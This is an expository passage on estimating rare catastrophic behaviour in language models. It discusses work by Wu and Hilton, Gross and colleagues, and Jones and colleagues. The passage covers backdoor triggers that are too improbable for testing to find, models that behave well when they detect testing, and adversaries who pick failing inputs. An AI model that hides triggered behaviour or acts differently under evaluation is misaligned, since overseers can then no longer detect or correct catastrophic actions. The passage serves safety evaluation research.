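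Wu and Hilton call their single-token violations unrealistic because a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and they suggest modeling inputs with a generative model instead of drawing tokens independently. They estimate small probabilities because of distribution shift, since a violation that is rare in training may become common in use, especially if an attacker chooses the prompts.

They also propose a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment prompt some probability, however small. A developer could then check whether the model would ever do something catastrophic, even if it behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

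The probabilities would be far smaller than in the experiments so far. If all 48,262 tokens are equally likely, a trigger of two particular tokens in fixed positions has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, already below the experiments' range. For a ten-token trigger, it is about 10⁻⁴⁷. An estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero, even though an attacker who knows the trigger needs only one prompt to use it.

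Gross and colleagues also suggest using a broad distribution to cover inputs that an adversary might choose. Their uniform distribution includes every valid list, so a proof of 100% accuracy would hold for any list an adversary chose. But a network with 99.92% accuracy still fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and an adversary could send only those.

Jones and colleagues hope that past prompts are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, which would let developers build evaluation sets from earlier usage or small trials. They concede that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may use it in new ways, and they leave the effects of these shifts to later work. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic during deployment, which would make it less vulnerable to shifts, but the forecast would still reflect a new attack only after someone had started to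 use it.
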